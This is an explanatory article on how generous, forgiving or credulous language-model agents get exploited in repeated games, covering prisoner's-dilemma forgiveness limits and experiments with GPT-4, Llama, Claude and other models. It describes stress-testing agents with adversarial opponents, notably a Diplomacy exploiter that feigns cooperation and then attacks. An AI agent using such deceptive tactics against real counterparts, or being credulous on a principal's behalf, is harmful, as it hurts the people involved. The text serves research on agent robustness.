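# How generous and forgiving language-model agents are exploited by selfish or adversarial counterparts

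## What makes a cooperative agent exploitable?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. It may buy, sell, negotiate or divide up work, often for a person or a firm. It often deals with another party that has its own interests, which may be a human, a simple program or another model. In experiments, chat models tend to cooperate at first, and some keep cooperating after the other side has cheated them. This works well with partners who cooperate in return, but a selfish or hostile counterpart that notices the habit can keep gaining while the agent loses.

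An opponent exploits an agent when it earns more by taking advantage of the agent than by cooperating with it, and leaves the agent worse off. If a counterpart cheats once but loses more to retaliation than it gained, it has harmed the agent without exploiting it, and it has no reason to try again. Whether an agent is exploitable therefore depends on its whole pattern of responses, which researchers have mostly studied in one small game.

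### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors score less than two cooperators. The game dates to early 1950, when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

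Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. If the players know which round is last, a selfish player defects in it because no response can follow. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Experimenters therefore usually end a match at random. The continuation probability, d, is the chance that another round follows the current one. A match lasts ten rounds on average at d = 0.9 and four at d = 0.75.

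Several strategies recur throughout the literature. Always-defect and always-cooperate ignore the other player's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection; it did so after one defection in ten in the tournaments between such programs and language models reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects for the rest of the match. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.

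Tit-for-tat owes its fame to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. People submitted 14 programs for the first and 63 for the second, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won both times. Axelrod credited five properties: it was nice (never the first to defect), provocable, forgiving, not envious of the opponent's score, and simple. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's entry won most of the others. It behaves much like tit-for-tat, but checks every 25 moves whether the opponent looks random or hostile, and if so starts defecting. Knight and colleagues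 also found that the original field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, and that several lesser-known entries did strongly against more varied opponents. Tit-for-tat's wins also don't prove that it is safe from exploitation, because a tournament score is an average over all the opponents entered. Tit-for-tat never outscores the opponent it is playing, and gets its points by cooperating with cooperative programs.

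### Generosity, forgiveness, credulity, weak bargaining

Writers often call an agent that loses out to its counterpart "too cooperative", but the term covers at least four different faults. Suppose a delegate agent is buying a used machine for its principal, the person it acts for. The principal would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, so any price in between leaves both better off. A competent buyer might settle near 80, but the delegate pays 95.

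A delegate that pays 95 when the seller would take 60 may be acting out of generosity, a willingness to give up its own payoff (here, its principal's) for the other party's benefit. If so, it would still pay 95 after learning that the seller would take 60.

Forgiveness is a response to a past wrong, as when an agent returns on the old friendly terms to a seller who delivered a broken machine last month. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) define forgiveness as the probability of cooperating after the other player has defected, and reciprocity as the probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated. Axelrod used "forgiving" more loosely, applying it to tit-for-tat because that strategy resumes cooperation once the opponent does. By Wolfe and Plotkin's definition, tit-for-tat has zero forgiveness. Even a purely selfish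 player may forgive a defection to restore a profitable relationship.

Credulity is acting on an opponent's false or unsupported statements. For example, the seller falsely claims to have a rival bid of 94, and the delegate pays 95 instead of the 80 it would otherwise have paid. Players can't exchange messages in the plain prisoner's dilemma, so an agent can appear sound in that game and still believe anything a seller tells it.

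The remaining case is a delegate that bargains badly without being kind or deceived. It opens at 90, concedes in large steps, or never works out what the seller would accept.

All four weaknesses lead the agent to overpay, but fixing one does little to fix another. Stricter retaliation will not help an agent that believes in bidders who don't exist, and checking every claim will not help one that wants the seller to do well. Forgiveness is the only one of the four for which we can use game theory to calculate a safe amount.

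### How much forgiveness is safe

One kind of cooperative agent opens by cooperating, always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its opponent defects. Strict tit-for-tat is the case q = 0, and always-cooperate is the case q = 1. Midway through a match in which both have cooperated so far, a selfish opponent might consider defecting once and then going back to cooperation.

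In the round of the defection it collects 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. The next round arrives with probability d. The opponent cooperates again, and the agent cooperates with probability q, so the opponent expects 3q points instead of 3, a loss of 3(1 − q). After that the agent sees a cooperative last move and everything is as before. The defection pays when

2 > 3d(1 − q), which is the same as q > 1 − 2/(3d).

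When a match continues after each round with probability d = 0.9, an agent that forgives more than about 26% of defections invites cheating. This limit rises toward 1/3 as d approaches 1, and falls to 11% at d = 0.75 and zero at d = 2/3. Below that, an opponent can profitably cheat even strict tit-for-tat, because retaliation comes too seldom to cancel the 2 points gained. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran their tournaments at continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Their generous tit-for-tat forgave 10% of the time, which was well within the limit in the longest matches and only just within it in the middle ones. In the shortest, no retaliation could have deterred a selfish opponent, because even grim trigger, the harshest punishment available, does so only when d is at least 1/2.

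An opponent that gains by defecting once can do it again as soon as the agent resumes cooperating, so the natural way to exploit the agent is to alternate between defecting and making peace. Always defecting is a cruder strategy that works only against more forgiving agents. It earns 5 in the first round and an average of 1 + 4q in each later round, which beats steady cooperation only when q exceeds 1 − 1/(2d), or 0.44 at d = 0.9. At that value of d, an alternating opponent can profitably exploit agents with q between 0.26 and 0.44, while an always-defect opponent cannot.

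*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines a partner as a nice strategy against which no opponent, however long its memory, can do better than full cooperation in an endless match. Checking this directly would mean comparing infinitely many opponents. The paper proves that if an agent reacts only to its opponent's last n moves, the opponent has a best reply that depends only on the opponent's own last n moves and involves no randomising. For n = 1 that leaves four candidates, which in practice amount to always cooperating, always defecting and alternating. The paper's preprint gives the general limit on forgiveness. With the standard payoffs the limit is 1/3, because stopping the alternator requires a limit of 1/3, which is stricter than the 1/2 needed to stop always-defect.

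In the donation game, a simplified version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other a larger benefit b. The safe limit on forgiveness is then 1 − c/b for an agent that always reciprocates cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin derive the condition from the difference between an agent's reciprocity (how often it cooperates after cooperation) and its forgiveness (how often it cooperates after defection). One more cooperative move costs the opponent c and raises the agent's later cooperation by that difference, so it returns b times the difference. Cooperating therefore benefits the opponent only if the difference exceeds c/b, regardless of how often the agent cooperates overall. An agent that cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and 50% after defection is not especially generous, but because the difference is only 0.1, it gives a selfish opponent almost no reason to cooperate.

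An agent that remembers more moves can be more forgiving, within limits. Glynatsi and colleagues show that in the donation game, an agent that remembers two moves must cut its cooperation by c/(2b) for each defection it remembers. When b is twice c, it may still cooperate 75% of the time after one defection, on average over which move was the defection, and 50% of the time after two. Tit-for-two-tats breaks this rule because it retaliates only after two defections in a row. Under the standard payoffs, an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 4 points a round against it and never triggers retaliation.

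These limits deter opponents who care about their own score, but not an adversary that defects out of malice or because someone programmed it to. Against always-defect, an agent with q = 0.1 averages 0.9 points a round, while strict tit-for-tat would average 1. The loss is small but continues for the whole match.

### Why strict retaliation is not the answer

Never forgiving avoids the risk that forgiveness carries, but it works only while nobody makes mistakes. Game theorists model mistakes as noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the move its strategy prescribed. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write strategies for the game and flipped each move with 10% probability in the noisy matches.

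If two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then retaliates against B's defection, and the pattern continues, with each player alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. They average 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Another error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long match, all four outcomes occur equally often and the average falls to 2.25, which two players tossing coins would also get, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out. Rarer errors only lengthen the time it takes to reach this average. Grim trigger does worse, since a single error ends cooperation for good.

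A little forgiveness repairs most of the damage from mistaken moves. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, two players that forgive 10% of defections average about 2.91 points a round over a long match. Raising forgiveness to one third, the safe limit, increases the average only to about 2.97.

Errors make forgiveness more necessary, but they also lower the limit on how much an agent can forgive without being exploited. For a version of the game where players take turns, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives this limit as 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b), where ε is the error rate. If b is twice c, errors in 5% of moves lower the permitted forgiveness after a one-sided defection from 0.50 to 0.44.

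Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, attribute the difficulty to players being unable to observe each other's intentions. An agent should forgive accidental defections and punish malicious ones, but the two look identical. Murase and Baek distinguish partners, as defined above, from rivals, which are strategies that never earn less than their opponent, whatever the opponent does. When errors are possible, no deterministic strategy with a one-round memory both sustains cooperation with copies of itself and guarantees that it never earns less than its opponent. With a two-round memory, 8 of the 65,536 deterministic strategies do both.

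Wolfe and Plotkin add some evidence that forgiveness can arise from self-interest. They simulated 2,500 players who gradually adjusted their reciprocity and forgiveness in whichever direction most improved their own payoff. When all players learned at the same speed, the population ended up always defecting. When learning speeds varied widely, forgiveness also collapsed at first, but then recovered and settled just under 1 − c/b.

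### Measuring exploitability

The most common test is to play the agent against an opponent that always defects and count how often the agent cooperates. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, call this the exploitability rate. They altered the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, to make it more agreeable, and its median exploitability rate rose from 0 to 0.44 over ten-round games. Its rate of retaliation against an opponent that moved at random fell from 1.00 to 0.25. The result covers only one model and one payoff table, but it shows that a single intervention can change several traits at once, which may be part of why the literature doesn't clearly separate them. Their "forgiveness rate" counts cooperation after the opponent has itself returned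 to cooperating, which is Axelrod's sense of the word, so even strict tit-for-tat would get a perfect score.

A strategic fingerprint is a more detailed measure. It gives the agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the agent defected, or both defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros estimate each probability as the share of times the agent cooperated after that outcome, and they found that fingerprints differed markedly between developers' models. The second and fourth probabilities measure forgiveness directly. However, a fingerprint accounts for only the previous round and averages over opponents. A tit-for-two-tats player would appear completely forgiving against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and almost unforgiving against one that always defects.

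Other studies report the payoff gap, the opponent's score minus the agent's. By this measure, an agent can count as exploited even when its opponent would have scored more by cooperating. In the matches of Willis and colleagues, strategies that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be aggressive averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative strategies, which averaged 1.55. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. Aggression therefore lowered the cooperative side's score, but a selfish opponent would have done better by cooperating too.

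A selfish opponent cares about how much it can get beyond the 3 points of mutual cooperation. The most demanding measure is this gain for the best opponent that anyone can find. The familiar strategies have the following results in an endless match without errors. The fingerprint entries follow the order given above, and the cooperation rates leave out the opening rounds.

| Agent | Fingerprint | Cooperation against always-defect | Payoff gap against always-defect | Best opponent earns per round |
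|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 10% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.4 | 1, 0.4, 1, 0.4 | 40% | 2 | 3.1 |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | needs two rounds | 0% | 0 | 4 |
| Always-defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

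Tit-for-two-tats has a spotless record against always-defect and loses more to the right opponent than anything here except always-cooperate. Win-stay lose-shift looks dreadful on the two middle columns, since it cooperates in every other round with an opponent that never does, yet that opponent collects 5 and 1 by turns and so only breaks even with honest cooperation. (In a match that may end, always-defect does come out slightly ahead, because it takes the 5 first.)

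The best-opponent measure is the strictest because it takes the maximum gain over all opponents. Each of the other measures fixes one opponent in advance, so an agent can pass by handling that opponent well. The opponent that gains the most need not be the one that wins by the widest margin. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* that optimal play against strategies with a one-round memory is often not extortionate.

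The maximum gain for an opponent can be calculated directly for strategies like those in the table. There is no short list of counter-strategies to check against a language model, because the model may respond to the wording of a prompt or to something that happened twelve rounds earlier. Experimenters have to search for the best opponent, for instance by training one against the model, and the gain they find is a lower bound on the maximum.

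## How do chat models treat an opponent that keeps defecting?

Scripted opponents, which follow a fixed rule, are the easiest to build, and an experimenter can calculate exactly how much payoff a model loses with each cooperative move against them. A model that loses to them will probably lose more to an opponent that searches for the model's weak points.

Suppose an opponent cooperates at random with probability p, whatever the model does. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating with it earns 3p points a round on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p. Each cooperative move loses the model 1 + p points and doesn't make the opponent any more likely to cooperate. Nothing at the start shows that the opponent is ignoring the model, so a few cooperative rounds are a reasonable way to find out. Cooperating after that only loses points. Many studies instead report whether the model cooperated more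 than people do, which a model can do without ending up worse off if its partner cooperates in return.

### Opponents that defect at random

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three chat models play 100-round matches against random opponents of this kind, with p ranging from 0 to 1. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open 70-billion-parameter models from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each match was repeated 100 times. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and the goal, which was to score as many points as possible in the long run. Before each move, the model also received a log of the last ten rounds with running totals. A model that misunderstands the game may appear generous by accident, so the researchers also quizzed the models on the rules and the history. The models answered most questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time, though Llama 2 miscounted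 until the researchers added the totals to the prompt.

Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer. Its cooperation then rose steeply, and it played much like always-cooperate once the opponent cooperated in more than about 70% of rounds. GPT-3.5 became lenient over the same range, but more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected, and didn't quite reach full cooperation with one that always cooperated. Llama 3's play resembled grim trigger throughout. It cooperated in nearly all rounds with the opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30% with every opponent that ever did, however rarely.

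Being lenient with opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds lost points. An agent that always cooperates with an opponent that defects in a fifth of rounds earns 2.4 points a round, while always defecting would earn it 4.2. The opponent averages 3.4, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, so an opponent that noticed the habit could defect one round in five indefinitely and stay ahead. (The one-third limit on safe forgiveness is the share of defections an agent can let pass, not the share of rounds in which the opponent defects.) None of the three models in any condition was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once, the combination that worked so well for tit-for-tat.

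Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3's play exploitative. Against opponents that never react, it also earned more than leniency did. It fell short only against the always-cooperator, earning 3 points a round when it could have earned 5 by defecting. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, may take those extra points. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B plays five fixed opponents whose strategies the prompt never reveals. In one round of a match against always-cooperate, the model's probability of defecting rises sharply once its reasoning has settled on what kind of opponent it faces.

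*Nicer Than Humans* compares the models with people using earlier laboratory experiments, in which most players always defected when conditions discouraged cooperation and otherwise played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than that. Their extra cooperation lowered their scores because they played a random opponent, which does not reciprocate. The people in the earlier experiments played other people, against whom the same moves might have been worthwhile.

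Fontana and colleagues also ran matches against an opponent that always defects, to decide how much of the history to show the models. Llama 2 switched to defection within five to ten rounds. When the prompt held the whole history, it soon began to cooperate more again, and after round 50 it cooperated almost every time. When the prompt held only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. Fontana and colleagues suggest two causes, a bias towards positive-sounding options and trouble using long prompts. The second would mean that the relapse came more from misreading the history than from forgiveness, and the steady defection with the shorter history points that way.

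The relapse gave always-defect about 250 points in the last 50 rounds. It must have earned at least 50 in the first 50, so its total was at least about 300, which is what a player earns from 100 rounds of mutual cooperation. GPT-3.5 also kept cooperating in about a fifth of rounds, and lost 0.2 points a round by doing so. Always-defect earned only 1.8 points a round against it, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. Llama 3 kept defecting whichever log it received.

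### Opponents that change course

A more dangerous opponent cooperates until the model is vulnerable. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) built such an opponent for a variant of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers exchange private messages and then move military units to capture territories called supply centres. In the variant, a player's score grows each year by the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of units it keeps, and the game stops after a set number of years. A country that disarms therefore scores well as long as its neighbours don't attack it. Of the models tested against copies of themselves, GPT-4 achieved the highest joint welfare.

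The exploiter plays as an ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players are down to ten units or three years have passed. It then switches to a program that other researchers trained to play the original war game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. That program seizes supply centres while the neighbours are weak. Once the program has captured more than ten, or when two years remain, the exploiter switches back to the GPT-4 agent, disarms and collects points.

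A single exploiter earned more than the same country did in games without exploiters. It did so by taking supply centres from the other players, who lost points as a result. The victims disarmed next to neighbours that were plainly attacking, left supply centres undefended and didn't organise a joint response. Mukobi and colleagues call the victims' output "extremely dovish and credulous" because it kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after the attacks began. Some of the damage probably came from the exploiter's greater tactical skill, though, since language models that were simply prompted to exploit the others did much less well than the trained program.

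On a simplified board with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that everyone can disarm early without tempting anyone to attack, provided that the others seize the supply centres of any player who rearms. The proof fails if they disarm two years before the end, because too little time remains to punish. The language-model agents disarmed but did not punish defectors. The experiment was small, with one game for each set of exploiters. The variant also has no base of skilled human players, so we cannot tell from these games whether people would have held out better.

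In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemma matches of known length. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that.

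GPT-4 scored higher against that opponent by refusing to forgive. Defecting for nine rounds against a cooperator brings 90 points, while nine rounds of mutual cooperation would have brought 72. The two players together got 10 points a round instead of 16, and only the opponent was worse off. Against an opponent that retaliated, the same refusal would have lowered GPT-4's score, because mutual defection gives each player only 5 points a round instead of 8. GPT-4 also cooperated less readily than people tend to. People often cooperate more when a match is likely to continue, but Akata and colleagues found no such adjustment in GPT-4.

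The experimenters checked whether the wording caused the low cooperation by reordering and relabelling the options, changing points to dollars or coins, adding cover stories and lengthening the matches. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% across the changes in labels, order and currency, except in two cases that used coins. When they told GPT-4 that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the first round. Cooperation returned when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This statement came from the experimenters, but a dishonest counterpart could make the same excuse.

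GPT-4 was far too trusting in Diplomacy and unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma. The design of the prisoner's dilemma experiment may explain much of this difference. Its prompt listed every past defection with the points it cost, the opponent could not write messages, and GPT-4 answered with a single letter. In Diplomacy, hostility shows only in how units move, and the attacker can send friendly messages throughout. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), whose tests include matches against always-defect and twelve other fixed strategies, reports that a model's developer matters as well.

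Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against a much wider range of opponents, in a tournament with 240 strategies that researchers have collected since Axelrod's. In some matches, both sides knew there would be 50 rounds. The others had a 5% chance of ending after each round, for an average of 20 rounds. Every pairing played 20 times under the standard payoffs. They report that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies, with an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round", a unit they don't explain. Wins are a poor guide to exploitability, since even tit-for-tat never wins a match. The models' lead grew more slowly against strategies that adapt, which Singh and colleagues take as a hint that such opponents can find patterns to exploit.

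In a second test, Singh and colleagues changed the opponent's strategy midway through the match. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation rate immediately dropped by about 20% and then slowly rose again. The researchers describe this rise as the models re-establishing a balanced response. If the opponent was still defecting, however, the models lost points by cooperating more, much as Llama 2 did when it relapsed.

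The paper's comparison of the models with people is hard to use. In its table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover from a switch and the human players took 5.4, yet the introduction describes the models as slower. Only ten people took part. The table also lists a payoff of 4.25 for the models against fixed opponents, with a cooperation rate of 81%. Under the standard payoffs, a player that cooperates that often can't average more than about 3.4, even if its opponent always cooperates. The table may combine figures from different parts of the matches, so it doesn't show whether the models lost points or merely cooperated more than people did.

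### Partners who never pay

Groups create a different problem, because an agent can't punish one free-rider without hurting everyone else. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a collective-risk game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a probability that the experimenters set. An equal split is 20 units per player, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units if the catastrophe doesn't happen and nothing if it does. Contributing therefore gives the group a higher expected payoff only when the risk is above 50%.

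The study tested five recent models of the kind firms might deploy in large numbers. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every risk above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target almost every time, whereas human groups in the original experiment reached it in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. At 90% risk, cooperating more than people do left each player with about 20 units instead of an expected 4 or less. At 10% risk, it left them with 20 when they could have expected 36.

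A very cautious player might still pay at 10% risk, so the tests with scripted partners give clearer evidence. One model played with five partners who never paid, or with five who always paid 4. The model's own payments could not help it in either case, because the pool was bound to miss the target in the first and reach it in the second. A model that doesn't know its partners are scripts may reasonably pay for a few rounds to see what they do, but that reason no longer applies once the history shows that the outcome can't change. The table gives the average number of units each model paid before and after that point.

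| Partners and timing | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners never pay: before | 8.5 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Partners never pay: after | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Partners always pay 4: before | 4.5 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Partners always pay 4: after | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

With partners who never pay, the target is out of reach by the end of the sixth round, or the seventh if the model has paid 4 every time. Three of the models stopped paying at about that point. Qwen3-235B paid another 12.1 of a possible 16 units over the next four rounds, for a total of about 30, compared with about 18 when it played with copies of itself. It may have been trying to make up the shortfall, but Huynh and colleagues didn't record the models' reasons. Its expected winnings fell by about three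 quarters. The free-riders didn't exploit it, since the pool missed the target anyway and its payments gained them nothing.

Across 1,000 games with scripted partners, including some who paid the fair share, the models played the highest-earning sequence of moves in only 186. In all 186, that sequence was to pay the fair share, which the models tend to do by default. But the title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a little too strong, because the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in payments for every model but Grok 4.20. The risk, alone or combined with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain half the variation in a perfect responder's payments.

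Misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain this behaviour. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the plan with the higher payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet in the game they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. Akata and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-4 played a coordination game against an opponent that alternated between two options. GPT-4 could predict the alternation from the fifth round onwards, but it kept choosing its preferred option until the prompt made it predict the opponent's move before choosing.

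Some models exploited others when Huynh and colleagues put two different models in the same group. Grok 4.20 pays far more than its share, and the other models took advantage. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players, so it kept 29.5 instead of the usual 20. Qwen3-235B paid 2 units a round and then often nothing in the last one, and groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Skipping the last payment saved the Qwen player 2 units, but if the group then missed the target at 90% risk, its expected winnings fell from 20 units to 2.2. It therefore hurt the others without exploiting them. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to pay slightly more than its share, and this small surplus was enough to make up for a Qwen player's missing payment.

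The prompt for these games never stated the player's goal, and it said that the group "must" reach the target. When the prompt instead said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly stopped paying when there was no risk. Qwen3-235B cut its payments from about 18 units to 5, and Grok 4.20 still paid 37. Huynh and colleagues tried that wording only in games between copies of the same model, so it is still unknown whether it would stop Qwen3-235B from paying when its partners never pay.

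## What happens to cooperative models in a mixed population?

A match against one defector shows how much a lenient agent loses to it, but not whether defectors would do well in a larger population, where they also meet other defectors and agents that retaliate. Evolutionary tournaments test this by having many strategies play one another. Strategies that score well gain copies and those that score badly disappear, much as firms might replace an agent that earns too little with a rival's. Whether a lenient agent survives depends on which other strategies are in the population.

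### Seven tournaments between chat models and classic programs

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of this kind under the standard payoffs. Six of them started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. The programs included tit-for-tat, its generous version, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, an alternator and a random player. They also included suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent, and a "Bayesian" program, which estimates which of four simple strategies it faces and plays the best reply.

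In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent once, for a total of 276 matches per phase. The prompt gave each model the payoffs, the goal of maximising its total score, the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 past moves. The model wrote a short rationale before each move.

After each phase, the researchers divided each strategy's average score per move by the mean over all strategies, squared the result and multiplied it by the strategy's number of copies. Squaring speeds up selection, so a strategy that scores 20% above the mean grows by 44%. They then rounded to whole agents and restored the total to 24 by copying the best strategy or removing the worst.

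With so few copies, rounding matters a lot. Before the final adjustment, a strategy with two copies keeps two unless it scores about 12% above the mean or 13% below it. In one run with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy over five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe that condition as a sweet spot for stable cooperation, but rounding would produce the same result whenever the scores were all fairly close.

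The table gives each model's cooperation rate and the number of copies it had in the last phase. The older models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models started with two copies, except in the last tournament, where they started with four.

| Models and chance of ending | OpenAI model: cooperation | OpenAI model: copies | Google model: cooperation | Google model: copies |
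|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 80.9% | 2 | 63.1% | 2 |
| Older, 25% | 80.2% | 2 | 47.3% | 2 |
| Newer, 10% | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
| Newer, 25% | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| Newer, 75% | 95.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 16 |
| Newer, 10%, random player re-added each phase | 87.3% | 2 | 84.4% | 3 |
| Three newer models, 10% | 95.7% | 3 | 92.5% | 6 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the OpenAI models' cooperativeness was "catastrophic in hostile environments". The evidence is the 75% run, the only one in which a model died out.

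### Why GPT-4o-mini died out

GPT-4o-mini played that run badly. At a continuation probability of 0.25, no punishment can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish opponent, so an agent that wants points should defect from the start. The prompt stated the 75% chance of ending, but GPT-4o-mini mentioned the match's length in only three of the ten rationales sampled from the run. In one of these, it noted the 75% chance and still argued for cooperating, to build trust in case the game went on. Gemini mentioned the match's length in 146 of 148 rationales. In the only one of those where it cooperated, it had miscalculated the average match as four rounds long.

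Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the result as the failure of a naive cooperator, but matches in this run averaged 1.33 rounds, and three in four ended after a single round. In a one-round match, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-cooperate all cooperate. Depending on the opponent's move, a player that cooperates gets 3 or 0 and one that defects gets 5 or 1, regardless of how either would have played later.

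The seven classic programs that open by cooperating all died out too. Two disappeared after the first phase, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat after the second, along with GPT-4o-mini, and grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and the alternator after the third. Grim trigger, which never forgives, lasted one phase longer than GPT-4o-mini. The two survivors, Gemini with 16 copies and suspicious tit-for-tat with 8, both open by defecting. By then almost every match was mutual defection, which earned each player 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would have earned in a cooperative population.

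The run hardly tested forgiveness. GPT-4o-mini defected only five times, always in retaliation. Its estimated probability of cooperating after being cheated was 0.167, which implies that it retaliated five times out of six. Each of those five matches ended before it could decide whether to cooperate again. (The paper reports 194 decisions by GPT-4o-mini in this run, but five defections at a cooperation rate of 95.7% imply about 116.) So GPT-4o-mini died out because it opened by cooperating in a game too short for that to be worthwhile, and it would probably have died out however strictly it retaliated.

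Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that the two models had such similar average scores over the run, 2.207 points a move for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o-mini. But the averages cover different phases. GPT-4o-mini played only while there were still many cooperators to play with, whereas most of Gemini's moves came in the last two phases, when it was earning about 1 point a round.

The researchers ran each condition once. The 75% result would probably recur if the run were repeated, because it follows directly from the payoffs. A few lucky match lengths could account for the differences of a copy or two among the other runs. The paper's text and tables disagree in places. For example, according to the text, GPT-3.5 lost ground in the 25% run, but the table lists two copies of it throughout. In all six longer-match runs, the OpenAI model survived despite cooperating more than its Google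 rival, and in one of them it gained a copy.

### What a defector could earn from each model

The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and dropped most of the classic programs. It began with four copies each of the three chat models, the Bayesian program and the random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so matches were long enough for forgiveness to show. Payne and Alloui-Cros published each model's strategic fingerprint from this tournament, which can be used to calculate how exploitable the model is.

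Suppose a model with a given fingerprint meets always-defect. After each round there are only two possible outcomes: the model cooperated and the opponent cheated it, or both defected. Write a for the model's probability of cooperating after being cheated, b for its probability after mutual defection, and x for the share of rounds in which it cooperates in the long run. A share x of rounds follows one in which the opponent cheated the model, and the rest follow mutual defection, so

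x = ax + b(1 − x), which gives x = b / (1 − a + b).

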